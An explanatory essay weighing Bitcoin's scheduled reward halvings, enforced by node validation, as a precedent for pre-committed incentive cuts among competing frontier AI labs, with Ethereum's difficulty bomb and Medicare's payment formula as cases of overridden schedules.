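# Bitcoin's scheduled reward halvings as a precedent for pre-committed incentive cuts in AI development

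## The question and the background it needs

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank or company in charge. Miners, who maintain its ledger, receive newly created bitcoins in return, and the number they receive halves about every four years. This schedule has been public since Bitcoin started in January 2009, and it keeps the total number of bitcoins permanently below 21 million. Admirers consider it a promise about money that no central bank has matched. *Bitcoin Runs on a Clock* (Molnar, 2026) describes the schedule as a commitment "known with certainty decades in advance". *Tokenomics* (Jermann and Xiang, 2024) treats Bitcoin as a case of perfect commitment, apart from a small chance that a version with different issuance rules will displace it.

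Companies that develop AI promise to test their systems for dangerous abilities and to slow down if safety work falls behind, but these promises tend to weaken when a rival presses ahead. Bitcoin's admirers say its falling reward makes its money supply dependable. Could a reward that falls on a published timetable similarly make AI companies behave more safely?

Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so most of it has to draw on two literatures that hardly refer to each other, one about cryptocurrencies and one about competition among AI developers. The nearest precedent is a passage in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) about smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out their terms automatically. It suggests that future AI agents able to develop AI or run AI companies could use these contracts to commit not to build systems above a certain capability without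 sufficient safeguards, as long as others do the same. Like Bitcoin, the proposal relies on software to enforce commitments, but it doesn't include a reward that shrinks over time.

### How Bitcoin pays its miners

Anyone can copy a digital file, so a digital currency needs a way to stop people spending the same coin twice. A bank does this by keeping the accounts. *Bitcoin*, the 2008 white paper by the pseudonymous Nakamoto, introduced a system that replaces the bank with a public ledger copied across many computers.

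Transactions enter the ledger in batches called blocks. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and changing the data produces a completely different hash. Each block contains the hash of the previous block, so the blocks form a chain, and anyone who changes an old block must also redo every block after it.

Proof of work makes redoing blocks expensive. To create a block, a miner must find a number to add to the block's data so that the block's hash begins with a required number of zeros. There is no known shortcut, so the miner's machines try one number after another until one fits. Checking the answer takes a single calculation. As *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains, the software resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, about every two weeks, so that a new block appears roughly every ten minutes however much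 computing power miners use.

Nakamoto called every computer in the network a "node", but here the word means a computer that checks every block against the rules and rejects any that break them. Miners spend computing power to write new blocks. Someone who runs a node without mining cannot add anything to the ledger but can refuse a block in which a miner has awarded itself too many coins.

Miners earn a block subsidy and transaction fees. The subsidy is the new bitcoins that a miner may create for itself in the first transaction of its block. The halvings apply only to this subsidy, which started at 50 bitcoins per block and has been 3.125 since April 2024. The fees are the difference between what the senders in the block put in and what their recipients get out.

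In Bitcoin, an honest miner builds valid blocks on the end of the chain with the most work behind it and broadcasts each block on finding it. A dishonest miner can try to take back its own payment. It pays a merchant, collects the goods, and meanwhile builds a secret version of the chain in which the money went elsewhere. If the secret chain overtakes the public one, the network switches to it and the merchant's payment disappears. The miner cannot create coins from nothing or spend other people's money, because nodes would reject the block.

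Nakamoto calculated the probability that an attacker who is *z* blocks behind eventually catches up. If *p* is the probability that honest miners find the next block and *q* is the probability that the attacker does, the result is (*q*/*p*)^*z* when *q* is smaller than *p*, and 1 otherwise. A fuller calculation allows for the head start that the attacker may build up while the merchant waits. Against an attacker with 10% of the computing power, a merchant who waits for five further blocks has less than a one in a thousand chance of losing the payment. To keep the risk that low, the merchant must wait for 24 blocks if the attacker has 30% of the power, and 340 if the attacker has 45%.

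Waiting longer before accepting a payment can't protect the recipient from a miner with more computing power than everyone else combined. For this case Nakamoto relied on incentives, in an argument that depends on new coins being worth collecting. A greedy miner could use that power to steal back payments or to collect new coins, and ought to find collecting coins more profitable, because theft would undermine the value of the miner's own holdings.

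### Promises that are best to make and later best to break

The economics of binding promises goes back to *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), in which Kydland and Prescott asked why a government that always does what is best at the moment can get worse results than one that follows a fixed rule. One of their examples is patents.

Suppose research on a new drug costs a company $60 million. Once the drug exists, it is worth $100 million to society if anyone may make it. Under a patent, the company charges a high price and some patients go without, so the drug is worth only $85 million: $70 million in profit to the company before research costs and $15 million to patients. Before the research starts, the government's best choice is to promise a patent. The company then expects to clear $10 million and does the research, and society gains $25 million after costs. Without the promise, the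 company would expect no profit from the drug and would not develop it.

Once the research is finished, the $60 million is spent whether or not the patent stands, and cancelling the patent raises the drug's value from $85 million to $100 million. A government that cares only about the public good should then break its promise. But the company can foresee this, so it never starts the research, and society loses the whole $25 million it would have gained if the government had been unable to break its promise.

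This is time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best to announce is no longer best to carry out when the time comes. The Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that this can happen without a conflict of aims between government and citizens or any unforeseen shock. It happens because whoever makes the later decision takes people's earlier decisions as settled, although people based them on what they expected the later decision to be. Choosing afresh each time does no harm only if those expectations had no effect on what people did, or if what they did had no effect on the outcome.

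Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to monetary policy. A government announces low inflation, and employers and workers settle on modest wage rises. The government is then tempted to inflate, because unexpected inflation lowers unemployment for a while. Employers and workers learn to expect this, so the country ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment than if prices had stayed stable.

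Pre-commitment means binding oneself now to a later action that one may then wish to avoid. A private issuer of digital money badly needs it because the issuer can always profit by selling more tokens, which dilutes those people already hold, and buyers know this. In Jermann and Xiang's model, an issuer who can make no binding promise and earns no fees cannot sell tokens at any positive price.

An AI company that promises to stop at a danger point faces the same temptation. If it promises early, it gives up little and may win over recruits, regulators and perhaps a rival who promises the same. When the danger point arrives, it already has most of those benefits but has yet to bear the losses from stopping. Unlike the government in the drug example, the company also has competitors, and binding itself against later temptation does not restrain them.

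### Frontier labs and what competition does to them

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Safety-relevant behaviour is what such a lab does to lower the risk of serious harm. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, researching how to keep them under control, safeguarding against misuse, and slowing or pausing when any of these lag behind. Publishing a policy counts only so far as it changes one of those things. These activities all use staff, computing power or time that could go into a stronger model.

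A lab would have reason to do too little of this even without rivals. Much of the harm from an AI system falls on people who neither make nor buy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as an ordinary market failure, in which a product's development cost leaves out part of its cost to society.

Rivalry between the companies is a second reason. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Their employers came close to conceding this in September, when the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Any of them could in theory have slowed down on its own that day, but the proposals depended on the companies acting together and, to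 an extent, on government regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use "racing" for full-speed development and "pacing" for holding capabilities back so that safety work can keep up. In their account, the obstacle to pacing is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows. Defection means gaining an advantage by ignoring a restraint that others observe, and the fear of it can be enough to make a lab race even if it would rather not. The same fear can distort a lab's safety rules. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes labs that set their risk thresholds too high to act on, to avoid falling behind.

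There is limited experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step along a track, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a 90% ceiling chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so, in the fullest version of the analysis. Players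 who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead.

An exploratory result from a game experiment gives some reason to doubt that changing the stakes, as a scheduled reward cut does, will change behaviour while each side is watching the other. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiment varied the penalty but kept the prize fixed, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a lab's failure could hurt everyone.

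Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that buy access to an AI model and bear costs when it proves unsafe. These firms will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. However, the pressure that the lab employees described comes from competition among developers, not customers.

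### A firm rule and a falling reward

Bitcoin's reward schedule is fixed in advance, and it reduces the reward over time. A schedule could have either feature without the other, though the two are easy to conflate.

A rule can be firm without reducing anything over time. The economist Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow by the same percentage every year, which the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes as a way to keep well-meaning policymakers from doing harm. In Nakamoto's white paper, each block adds a constant amount of new coins, and fees take over once a predetermined number is in circulation. That rule would have capped Bitcoin's supply without any halvings, which were introduced with the software, according to *Estimating the Impact of the Bitcoin Halving on Its Price* (2025).

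Rewards also fall without any rule requiring it. A company's profit margin shrinks when competitors cut their prices, and a miner's income in dollars drops when the price of bitcoin does. Jermann and Xiang followed 1,856 cryptocurrency tokens and found that the average growth rate of supply declines with age and settles at about 0.25% a month, in a market where some issuers follow strict rules and others keep wide discretion. Part of that decline is arithmetic, since a constant number of new coins is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. In their model, the issuers most able to keep a promise choose lower long-run growth but take longer to reach it.

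The firm rule and the smaller reward also affect people differently. A firm rule changes what they expect of one another. If every lab were sure that its rivals had to slow down at a certain point, it could slow down too without fear of being overtaken, however large the profits at stake. A smaller reward could weaken the motive to race even if nobody had promised anything, because there would be less to gain, provided that the labs saw the cut coming. Evidence that Bitcoin's rule has held bears only on the first mechanism, not on whether shrinking a reward makes anyone more careful.

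On that second point Bitcoin may be an awkward model, because its subsidy pays miners for the conduct that keeps the ledger secure. Each halving cuts that pay, and the schedule is meant to limit the supply of coins, not to improve how miners act. In AI, the extra profit from arriving first largely rewards speed. Cutting that profit could make labs safer for a reason that Bitcoin does not illustrate. Cutting the income that pays for labs' safety work, however, would repeat the part of Bitcoin's design that worries people who study its security.

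## The halving rule, the 21 million ceiling and the number 64

Bitcoin's firm rule and its falling reward both come from GetBlockSubsidy, a short function in Bitcoin Core, the software that most nodes run. The function takes a block's height (its position in the chain, counting from zero) and returns the largest number of new coins that the block's miner may create.

### The function line by line

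ma.ttias.be's *Dissecting the code responsible for the Bitcoin halving* (2020) goes through the current code. The first line divides the block's height by 210,000 and drops the remainder, which gives the number of halvings so far. For block 620,000 the division gives 2.95, so the count is two, and it stays at two until block 630,000. The next line returns a subsidy of zero if the count has reached 64. For any smaller count, the function starts from 50 bitcoins and halves that amount once for each halving.

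The software counts money in satoshis, of which there are 100 million in a bitcoin, so the starting subsidy of 50 bitcoins is 5,000,000,000 satoshis. Computers store this number in binary, as ones and zeros. Removing the last digit of a binary number halves it and drops any remainder, just as removing the last digit of a decimal number divides it by ten. Programmers call this a right shift. Shifting 5,000,000,000 by three places leaves 625,000,000 satoshis, or 6.25 bitcoins, which was the subsidy from May 2020 to April 2024.

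The calculation uses only the block count, so the price of bitcoin and the number of miners do not affect it. Nobody has to judge when a cut is due, because every node can count blocks for itself. The arithmetic has stayed the same since 2009, although the function was once called GetBlockValue and added transaction fees to its result.

The function counts blocks, so halvings come only approximately every four years. At one block every ten minutes, 210,000 blocks take 1,458 days, about three days short of four years. The actual eras have been shorter because, as computing power grows, miners find blocks more often than every ten minutes until the next difficulty reset. The second era lasted three years and seven months. The table below follows Bitcoin Wiki's *Controlled supply* and, for future dates, Bitcoin Institute's *Bitcoin monetary design*.

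| Era | Begins | First block | Subsidy (bitcoins) | New coins in the era | Share of all coins issued by its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2009 | 0 | 50 | 10,500,000 | 50% |
| 2 | November 2012 | 210,000 | 25 | 5,250,000 | 75% |
| 3 | July 2016 | 420,000 | 12.5 | 2,625,000 | 87.5% |
| 4 | May 2020 | 630,000 | 6.25 | 1,312,500 | 93.75% |
| 5 | April 2024 | 840,000 | 3.125 | 656,250 | 96.88% |
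| 6 | about 2028 | 1,050,000 | 1.5625 | 328,125 | 98.44% |
| … | | | | | |
| 33 | about 2136 | 6,720,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0021 | 100% |
| 34 onwards | about 2140 | 6,930,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

### Most of the coins came early

Each era issues as many coins as all later eras combined, apart from rounding. Half of all bitcoins were issued in the first four years, when few people had heard of the system. Nakamoto told the first users in *Bitcoin v0.1 released* that an ordinary PC could generate coins in a few hours. Miners produced the 20 millionth coin in March 2026, according to The Block's *Bitcoin's mined supply hits 20 million milestone* (2026), and the last million will take about 114 more years.

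Each halving cuts the block subsidy by the same percentage but by fewer coins than the last. The first took 25 bitcoins off the subsidy for each block. The one in April 2024 took off 3.125, and the next, probably in April 2028, will take off about 1.56. Anyone who copied this schedule would make by far the largest cuts at the start.

A reward that starts high and then falls also favours whoever arrives early. In Bitcoin, a rush of miners mainly changes who gets the coins and does little to speed up issuance, because the difficulty resets keep blocks about ten minutes apart. AI development has no equivalent of the difficulty reset. If the profit from a leading model were going to halve on a known date, a lab would have a reason to finish its model before then, and hurrying would also bring the dangerous capabilities sooner.

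### Where the 21 million comes from

The ceiling is the sum of what all the eras can issue:

210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

The series in the last bracket approaches 2, because its first term is 1 and each later term halves the remaining gap. The total is therefore 210,000 × 50 × 2, or 21 million.

The true maximum is slightly lower than 21 million because the function drops fractions of a satoshi. The first nine halvings divide evenly, but the tenth, around 2048, cuts 9,765,625 satoshis to 4,882,812, losing half a satoshi per block. Later halvings lose more fractions. The 33 subsidies that the function pays add up to 9,999,999,989 satoshis, 11 fewer than the 10 billion that exact halving without end would give. Each subsidy applies to 210,000 blocks, so the total shortfall is 0.0231 of a bitcoin, and the rule can issue at most 20,999,999.9769 bitcoins.

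Neither this figure nor 21 million appears in the function. Nakamoto gave the round number in the announcement that accompanied the software. Lopp's *How is the 21 Million Bitcoin Cap Defined and Enforced?* explains that a node checks that the miner of each block has paid itself no more than that block's subsidy and fees, without adding up the coins in existence. If every block passes, the total cannot exceed the sum of the series. Users can audit the total with a separate command that adds up all unspent coins.

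Bitcoin Core contains a constant that makes any single amount above 21 million bitcoins invalid. Developers added it in 2010, after an attacker exploited a flaw to create coins from nothing. Bitcoin Core's *amount.h File Reference* describes it as a "sanity check", not the total money supply. The two are easy to confuse, and in February 2014 *Add scarcity unit test* (sdaves, 2014) proposed testing Bitcoin's scarcity by checking this constant. The developer Gregory Maxwell replied that the finite supply comes from the series of subsidies. Another developer, Pieter Wuille, suggested lowering the constant to one million. The software would still accept the existing chain, even though far more than a million bitcoins were in circulation.

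A test in Bitcoin Core's *validation_tests.cpp* checks the real limit. It adds up the subsidies through block 14,000,000, sampling every thousandth block, and fails unless the total is exactly 2,099,999,997,690,000 satoshis. The test helps developers catch mistakes before they release new software, but nodes don't run it when they check blocks. In *test*, l0rinc (2024) proposed a version that added up every block separately. Reviewers rejected it as a duplicate, although one called the limit "arguably the most important feature of bitcoin".

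The number of coins that people can use will be lower still, because miners may claim less than the maximum the rule allows. Bitcoin Wiki records one miner who claimed one satoshi too little in block 124,724, and another who mistakenly destroyed the whole 12.5-bitcoin subsidy in block 501,726.

### Why there will not be 64 halvings

Bitcoin's subsidy will fall to zero at the 33rd halving, at block 6,930,000 in about 2140, although people who read the code often conclude from the number 64 that there will be 64 halvings. The starting amount of 5,000,000,000 satoshis lies between 2 to the power 32 (about 4.29 billion) and 2 to the power 33 (about 8.59 billion), so one whole satoshi remains after 32 halvings. The 33rd leaves a fraction of a satoshi, which the function rounds down to zero.

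The number 64 comes from how Bitcoin Core stores each amount, in 64 binary digits, or bits. Bitcoin Core is written in C++, which doesn't define what happens when a program shifts a 64-bit number by 64 places or more, so the result can depend on the machine. Common processors use only part of the shift count, so shifting by 64 places does nothing, and shifting by 65 is the same as shifting by one. The test for 64 stops the function before it attempts such a shift.

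Even people who study the code closely can miss this. The walk-through on ma.ttias.be at first treated the test as unimportant, and added the explanation after a reader supplied it. In *Mining*, bitnitdit (2018) proposed replacing 64 with 32 to match the number of useful shifts. The developers declined, partly because the existing test works for any starting subsidy, while 32 would have worked only for Bitcoin's.

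### BIP 42 and the repair of an automatic rule

Nakamoto's original function had no such test. At block 13,440,000, around 2264, the count of halvings would have reached 64, and on common processors the subsidy would have jumped from zero back to 50 bitcoins. The schedule would then have repeated about every 255 years, issuing another 21 million coins each time. Blockworks' *126 million BTC?* (2025) puts the supply at 126 million coins by 3417.

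In March 2014 an anonymous contributor, ditto-b (2014), reported the flaw to Bitcoin's developers in *GetBlockValue() only works as expected upto block 13,440,000*. Someone had already described it on a Bitcoin forum. The developer Gavin Andresen labelled it low priority. Nine days later ditto-b submitted *Fix for GetBlockValue() after block 13,440,000*, which forces the subsidy to zero from the 64th halving.

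Peter Todd, a developer, objected that the project should use the time available to study the issue more carefully. He was probably half joking and did not press the point, but there was a reasonable case for waiting. The flaw would have no effect for roughly 250 years, while a mistake in the fix could split the network at once, because this code decides which blocks are valid. Another developer, laanwj, thought the change was safe but did not want to approve it alone because it touched such a critical part of the software.

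A participant called aceat64 joked in reply that delay was dangerous because some miners alive in 2014 might live long enough to profit from the flaw, particularly "toddlers or infants in charge of sizeable farms". Nobody stood to gain from a restart in 2014, but by 2250, miners who had lived on fees alone for a century would have had 50 bitcoins a block to gain if the flaw remained. Bitcoin's developers were able to act long before that temptation arose, whereas Kydland and Prescott's government is tempted once the drug exists. Maxwell did not think the miners' wishes would matter even in 2250, because a miner whose rules differ from those of the other nodes is, in effect, not mining Bitcoin.

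Developers propose changes to Bitcoin in numbered documents called Bitcoin Improvement Proposals, or BIPs. Wuille (2014) published BIP 42, *A finite monetary supply for Bitcoin*, on 1 April 2014 as an April Fools' joke that was also a real specification. Wuille pretends that Nakamoto meant the supply to grow for ever, like a series of newly discovered gold mines, and presents a finite supply as "a controversial change". The document also dates the change to 2214, about fifty years too early. Andresen added the fix to the software two days after BIP 42 was published. Lopp (2024), in *The Untold Story of ditto-b*, notes that the developers did not first ask miners to signal their support, though they have for other rule changes, and suggests that they assumed agreement because the change was a bug fix.

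Calling it a bug was a judgement, because the code, as it ran on ordinary machines, would have issued coins without limit, whereas Nakamoto had announced a limit of 21 million. The developers treated the announcement as the real rule. One of them, Luke Dashjr, told Blockworks that the fix kept to "the behaviour everyone expected", and that future processors might not have produced the restart anyway. In the same article, the Bitcoin historian Rizzo points out that developers have not always followed such expectations. Nakamoto also said that the block size limit would rise, and most early users expected it to, but the developers left it unchanged.

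The schedule cuts the subsidy automatically, but people still had to notice the flaw, agree on what the rule was supposed to do and change the code. This repair was about as easy as such repairs can be, because it took only a few lines and nobody's income was at stake. A reward schedule for AI companies would probably depend on terms much harder to define than a count of blocks, and the companies arguing over a correction would themselves gain or lose by it.

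Bitcoin needs a more difficult repair before its last subsidy. Each block carries a timestamp that counts the seconds since 1970 in 32 bits, and the rules require it to be later than the median timestamp of the previous 11 blocks. According to *Year 2038 problem and year 2106 chain halting*, a post on the developers' mailing list, the available numbers run out on about 7 February 2106, after which no new block can be valid. The post proposes a hard fork, a rule change that older software rejects, which can split the chain in two if some users do not upgrade. In December 2025, *Does GCC preclude a soft fork to handle timestamp overflow?* (Doman, 2025) was still exploring whether a soft fork, which older software would accept, could fix the problem instead. Without a repair, at the present pace, the chain will stop about 34 years before the schedule ends, with only about one bitcoin left to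 issue.

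## Why Bitcoin's schedule has held and other schedules have not

Bitcoin's halving schedule has held because thousands of computers check every block against it. Anyone can edit their own copy of the code, so a miner could delete the halvings from the GetBlockSubsidy function and claim 50 bitcoins a block instead of 3.125. The miner would gain nothing, because the other computers would reject those blocks.

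### What happens to a miner who claims too much

On 10 July 2019 AntPool, a mining pool (a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the income), found block 584,802 and claimed about 13.27 bitcoins for it. The block's only transaction was the coinbase, in which a miner pays itself, so there were no fees to collect and the pool was entitled only to the subsidy, then 12.5 bitcoins. *AntPool Mines Invalid Block, Loses 12.5 BTC Reward* (crypto.news, 2019) reproduces one node's log, which records the error "coinbase pays too much". The Next Web (2019) reported that eight nodes running different programs and versions rejected the block. AntPool lost the whole subsidy, worth about $146,000, not just the excess.

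That overclaim was probably a software error, but a deliberate one would fail in the same way. The miner writes the inflated payment into the block before starting the expensive search for a valid hash. Nodes check the payment only when the miner broadcasts the finished block, and they reject the block. Other miners continue from the previous block, so the extra coins exist only in a version of the ledger that nobody else uses. The miner can't correct the amount and resubmit the block without starting the search again.

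Miners also can't sell the coins before anyone objects. Bitcoin's developer guide, *Block Chain*, explains that they must wait at least 100 blocks, or about 17 hours, before spending a coinbase payment. Adding more blocks on top of an invalid one doesn't help. When the mining company Marathon Digital broadcast an invalid block during an experiment, tens of thousands of nodes rejected it, and according to Protos' *Marathon Digital accidentally releases block with extra bitcoin*, they would not accept any block that followed it.

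A miner with a majority of the hash rate could reverse its own payments, as Nakamoto feared, but could not award itself more bitcoin than the rules allow. A block with an excessive reward is invalid, and nodes follow the chain with the most work only if all its blocks are valid.

Pools still make the mistake occasionally. b10c (2025), in *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks*, found that AntPool and several apparently linked pools had their machines working on oversized claims on three days in December 2024 and again in March 2025. The largest claim was about 0.16 bitcoin over the limit, and in March the pools spent about 35 seconds on work that could not have paid them anything. b10c attributed this to a bug. These cases show that nodes apply the limit reliably, but they all look like accidents, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if most miners and several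 large exchanges campaigned together for a higher limit.

### Cutting the subsidy is easier than raising it

Such a campaign would have to change the rule that nodes apply. How hard that is depends on whether the change tightens the rules or widens them. Manning's *Chapter 11. Bitcoin upgrades* calls the first a soft fork and the second a hard fork.

In principle, miners could use a soft fork to impose a lower subsidy on users who never agreed to it. If miners with most of the hash rate agreed to limit the subsidy to 2 bitcoins, nodes running the old software would accept their blocks, since a miner may always claim less than the maximum. The majority would refuse to build on any block that claimed 3.125. Their chain would grow faster than the minority's, so old nodes would follow it without changing their software.

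Suppose the same miners wanted a reward of 6.25 bitcoins per block. Old nodes would reject every block that paid this amount, however long the new chain grew. The ledger would split into two chains that share a history, and anyone who had not installed the new software would still be using the old currency. An increase is therefore a hard fork, and it succeeds only if the people who accept bitcoin as payment switch too.

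Hard forks are possible when nobody objects. The developer guide describes an accidental hard fork, which ended when upgraded nodes temporarily went back to tighter limits, and an intentional one, in which developers later lifted those limits. Neither fork took money from anyone, whereas an increase in the subsidy would.

Miners currently create about 164,000 new bitcoins a year, which is 0.8% of the 20 million in existence. Going back to 6.25 bitcoins a block would double that. Miners would receive the extra coins, and existing holders would own a smaller share of the total. Many holders bought bitcoin because its supply is limited, and they can keep that limit by not changing their software. Miners who moved to a new chain with the higher reward without them would earn twice as many coins, but few people would buy those coins. Miners also own bitcoin and specialised machines whose value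 depends on its price, so they may not want an increase either.

Holders who leave their coins with an exchange have less direct control, because they don't check blocks themselves and depend on whichever software the exchange runs. A hard fork backed by the largest exchanges would therefore be much harder to resist than one that only miners wanted.

### How much commitment a blockchain provides

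Jermann and Xiang treat Bitcoin as a case of almost perfect commitment, allowing for a small risk of this kind of hard fork. In their model, each issuer of digital tokens has some probability of keeping to its announced plan, and otherwise chooses a new plan to suit itself. Even with extreme assumptions about everything else, the model can explain long-run supply growth below 5% a year only if that probability is at least about 0.9. The supply of many tokens grows more slowly than 5% a year, so Jermann and Xiang infer that the issuers of those tokens are strongly committed.

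They also looked for signs of what makes a commitment strong. Among 299 tokens with ownership data, those with a larger share of small holders tended to have lower long-run supply growth. A share ten percentage points higher went with monthly growth about half a percentage point lower. They suggest that big stakeholders have the incentive, and sometimes the power, to change a token's issuance for their own benefit. This fits the account of Bitcoin above, but ownership alone explains only about 3% of the variation in supply growth between tokens, and a correlation cannot show that small holders restrain issuers.

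In a model by Cong, Li and Wang, a platform that issues tokens invests too little because its owners' interests conflict with its users', and blockchain technology reduces the problem by making the platform's commitments more credible. But putting a rule on a blockchain doesn't determine who can change it. One of Jermann and Xiang's own examples is MakerDAO, a lending project whose white paper allows it to issue extra tokens in some circumstances, which it did after losses in March 2020. Ethereum's developers postponed one of its rules six times, even though the rule ran as automatically as Bitcoin's.

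### Ethereum's difficulty bomb

Ethereum is the largest cryptocurrency network after Bitcoin. It started in July 2015 with proof of work, but its developers intended to move to proof of stake, in which the people who create blocks deposit coins instead of spending computing power. The change would need a hard fork, and miners had a strong reason to stay on the old chain because the change would make their machines useless.

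*Ethereum Protocol Update 1* (Tual, 2015) announced a mechanism to deal with this. From block 200,000, the software would add a term to the mining difficulty that doubled every 100,000 blocks, or about every two and a half weeks. The term would be too small to notice for roughly a year. Then blocks would arrive more and more slowly until nobody could find one. Tual wrote that this "elegantly guarantees a hard-fork point" within 16 months. The mechanism became known as the difficulty bomb, and the eventual freeze as the Ice Age. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Ethereum Classic Hard Forks; Defuses ‘Difficulty Bomb’*, the Ethereum Foundation built it to force itself, as well as the community, to act.

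Ethereum switched to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, more than seven years after Tual's post. The table lists the six postponements, with dates from the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol History*. The last column comes mainly from the developers' forecasts in Ethereum Improvement Proposals.

| Date | Upgrade | When the bomb would next slow the network |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Byzantium | End of 2018 |
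| February 2019 | Constantinople | October 2019 (when the slowdown began) |
| January 2020 | Muir Glacier | About July 2021 |
| August 2021 | London | December 2021 |
| December 2021 | Arrow Glacier | June 2022 |
| June 2022 | Gray Glacier | Mid-September 2022 |

Each upgrade made the software calculate the bomb from a block number lower than the real one. By the end, the gap was 11.4 million blocks, or about five years. Three of the upgrades made no other change. Developers give glacier names to upgrades that only delay the Ice Age (Beiko, 2022, *Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement*).

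Ethereum's developers delayed the difficulty bomb for much the same reasons each time. Proof of stake was late, and the bomb was about to make the existing network worse for everyone. By late 2019 the average time between blocks had risen from 13.1 to 14.3 seconds, and Conner (2019) predicted in *EIP-2384* that it would exceed 30 seconds by February. Before the sixth delay, developers found bugs while testing the new system. "Delaying it gives you time," one of the developers, Thomas Jay Rush, told BNN Bloomberg, though he admitted that it looked bad. Rush had helped write the proposal for the fifth delay, *EIP-4345* (Beiko, Hancock and Rush, 2021).

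Formally, Ethereum's developers had no more power than Bitcoin's. They could publish new software, but it took effect only if the people who ran nodes installed it. Because of the difficulty bomb, however, an Ethereum user who ignored one of these upgrades stayed on a chain that was slowing to a halt, while a Bitcoin user who ignores an upgrade keeps a working currency with the old schedule. The bomb could force people to accept a hard fork, but it could not make developers finish proof of stake, because a hard fork that only moved the deadline would also stop the slowdown. Nobody had a reason to oppose such a delay, since slower blocks would have reduced miners' income and inconvenienced users, and the developers needed the time.

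The bomb did put pressure on people who disagreed with the developers. The first postponement came with a cut in the block reward from 5 to 3 ether, Ethereum's currency. Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP) 649 argued that a delay alone would suddenly raise miners' pay, because blocks would come faster, and that a lower reward would make miners less likely to split the chain. In *EIP-1227*, SmeargleUsedFly (2018) proposed removing the bomb for good and complained that users who opposed the delay and reward cut had no real choice, since the old chain was already taking more than 30 seconds per block. The proposal was not adopted. Ethereum Classic, a breakaway network whose supporters did not want proof of stake, had already removed its copy of the bomb in January 2017.

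### Medicare's payment formula

In 1997 Congress adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate formula for Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. The formula set a target for total spending on doctors' services that grew roughly in line with the economy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015), doctors' rates rose by about as much as their costs while spending stayed within the target. If spending went over, the formula cut rates in later years, by up to 7% a year, until Medicare had recovered the excess.

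Spending first exceeded the target in 2002, and rates fell by 4.8%. Congress allowed no other cut under the formula. Between 2003 and April 2014 it passed 17 laws to override the reductions. Two of these laws lasted only a month, while others lasted a year or two. In 2010 Congress let an override expire at the end of May, passed the next one in late June, and applied the higher rates retroactively.

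Each time Congress postponed a cut to Medicare's payment rates, the next scheduled cut grew larger, which gave Congress a better excuse to postpone again. Spending above the target accumulated as a debt that later cuts had to recover, and from 2006 Medicare also had to calculate the rate for the year after each override as if the override had never happened. The cut due in January 2012 had reached 27.4%. A Bitcoin halving that has taken place leaves no shortfall for later halvings to recover.

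Congress could change Medicare's formula for paying doctors by ordinary law, and the doctors who would lose from the cuts were well organised. The American Medical Association and other medical groups campaigned for repeal for more than a decade, according to *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement* (2015). The cuts would have saved money for taxpayers and for Medicare patients, whose premiums cover about a quarter of the cost of this part of the programme. But each stood to save only a little, and patients had reason to worry that doctors would turn them away if rates fell by a fifth. One of the 2010 laws overriding the cuts was called the Preservation of Access to Care for Medicare Beneficiaries and Pension Relief Act.

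Even so, Congress took 12 years to abolish a rule that it would not follow. Lawmakers could not agree on a replacement, and official cost estimates had to assume that the cuts would happen. Freezing doctors' rates for ten years would therefore cost $273 billion, according to a July 2012 estimate, while a short override cost much less. The estimate fell by half in 2013 after spending grew more slowly than expected. *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts* (Backer, 2015) reports that the Senate voted for repeal by 92 to 8 in April 2015. President Obama signed the law two days later. It prevented a 21% cut and replaced the formula with fixed yearly changes.

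### When postponing is the better choice

Congress and Ethereum's developers may well have been right to override their schedules. If the developers had let the difficulty bomb run in 2019, they would have frozen a working network because its replacement was late, and harmed mostly users. If they had switched to proof of stake on time, they would have put everyone's money on unfinished software. Kydland and Prescott's argument for binding rules concerns promises that people rely on, such as a patent, and probably few people had made plans that depended on Ethereum freezing.

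The Medicare formula had a defect that would have justified changing it even without pressure from doctors. It cut every doctor's rates when total spending was too high. A doctor who ordered fewer unnecessary tests received the same cut as one who ordered more, so the collective penalty gave individual doctors no reason to order fewer.

A rule can still have some effect when it is overridden. Ten of the 17 Medicare laws froze doctors' rates and none raised them by more than 2.2%, whereas rates had roughly kept up with costs in the formula's first years. Doctors may have seen a freeze as a good result because the alternative was a large cut. The difficulty bomb likewise gave Ethereum's developers a deadline, and the last two postponements were short. A single case cannot show whether the move to proof of stake would have taken even longer without the bomb.

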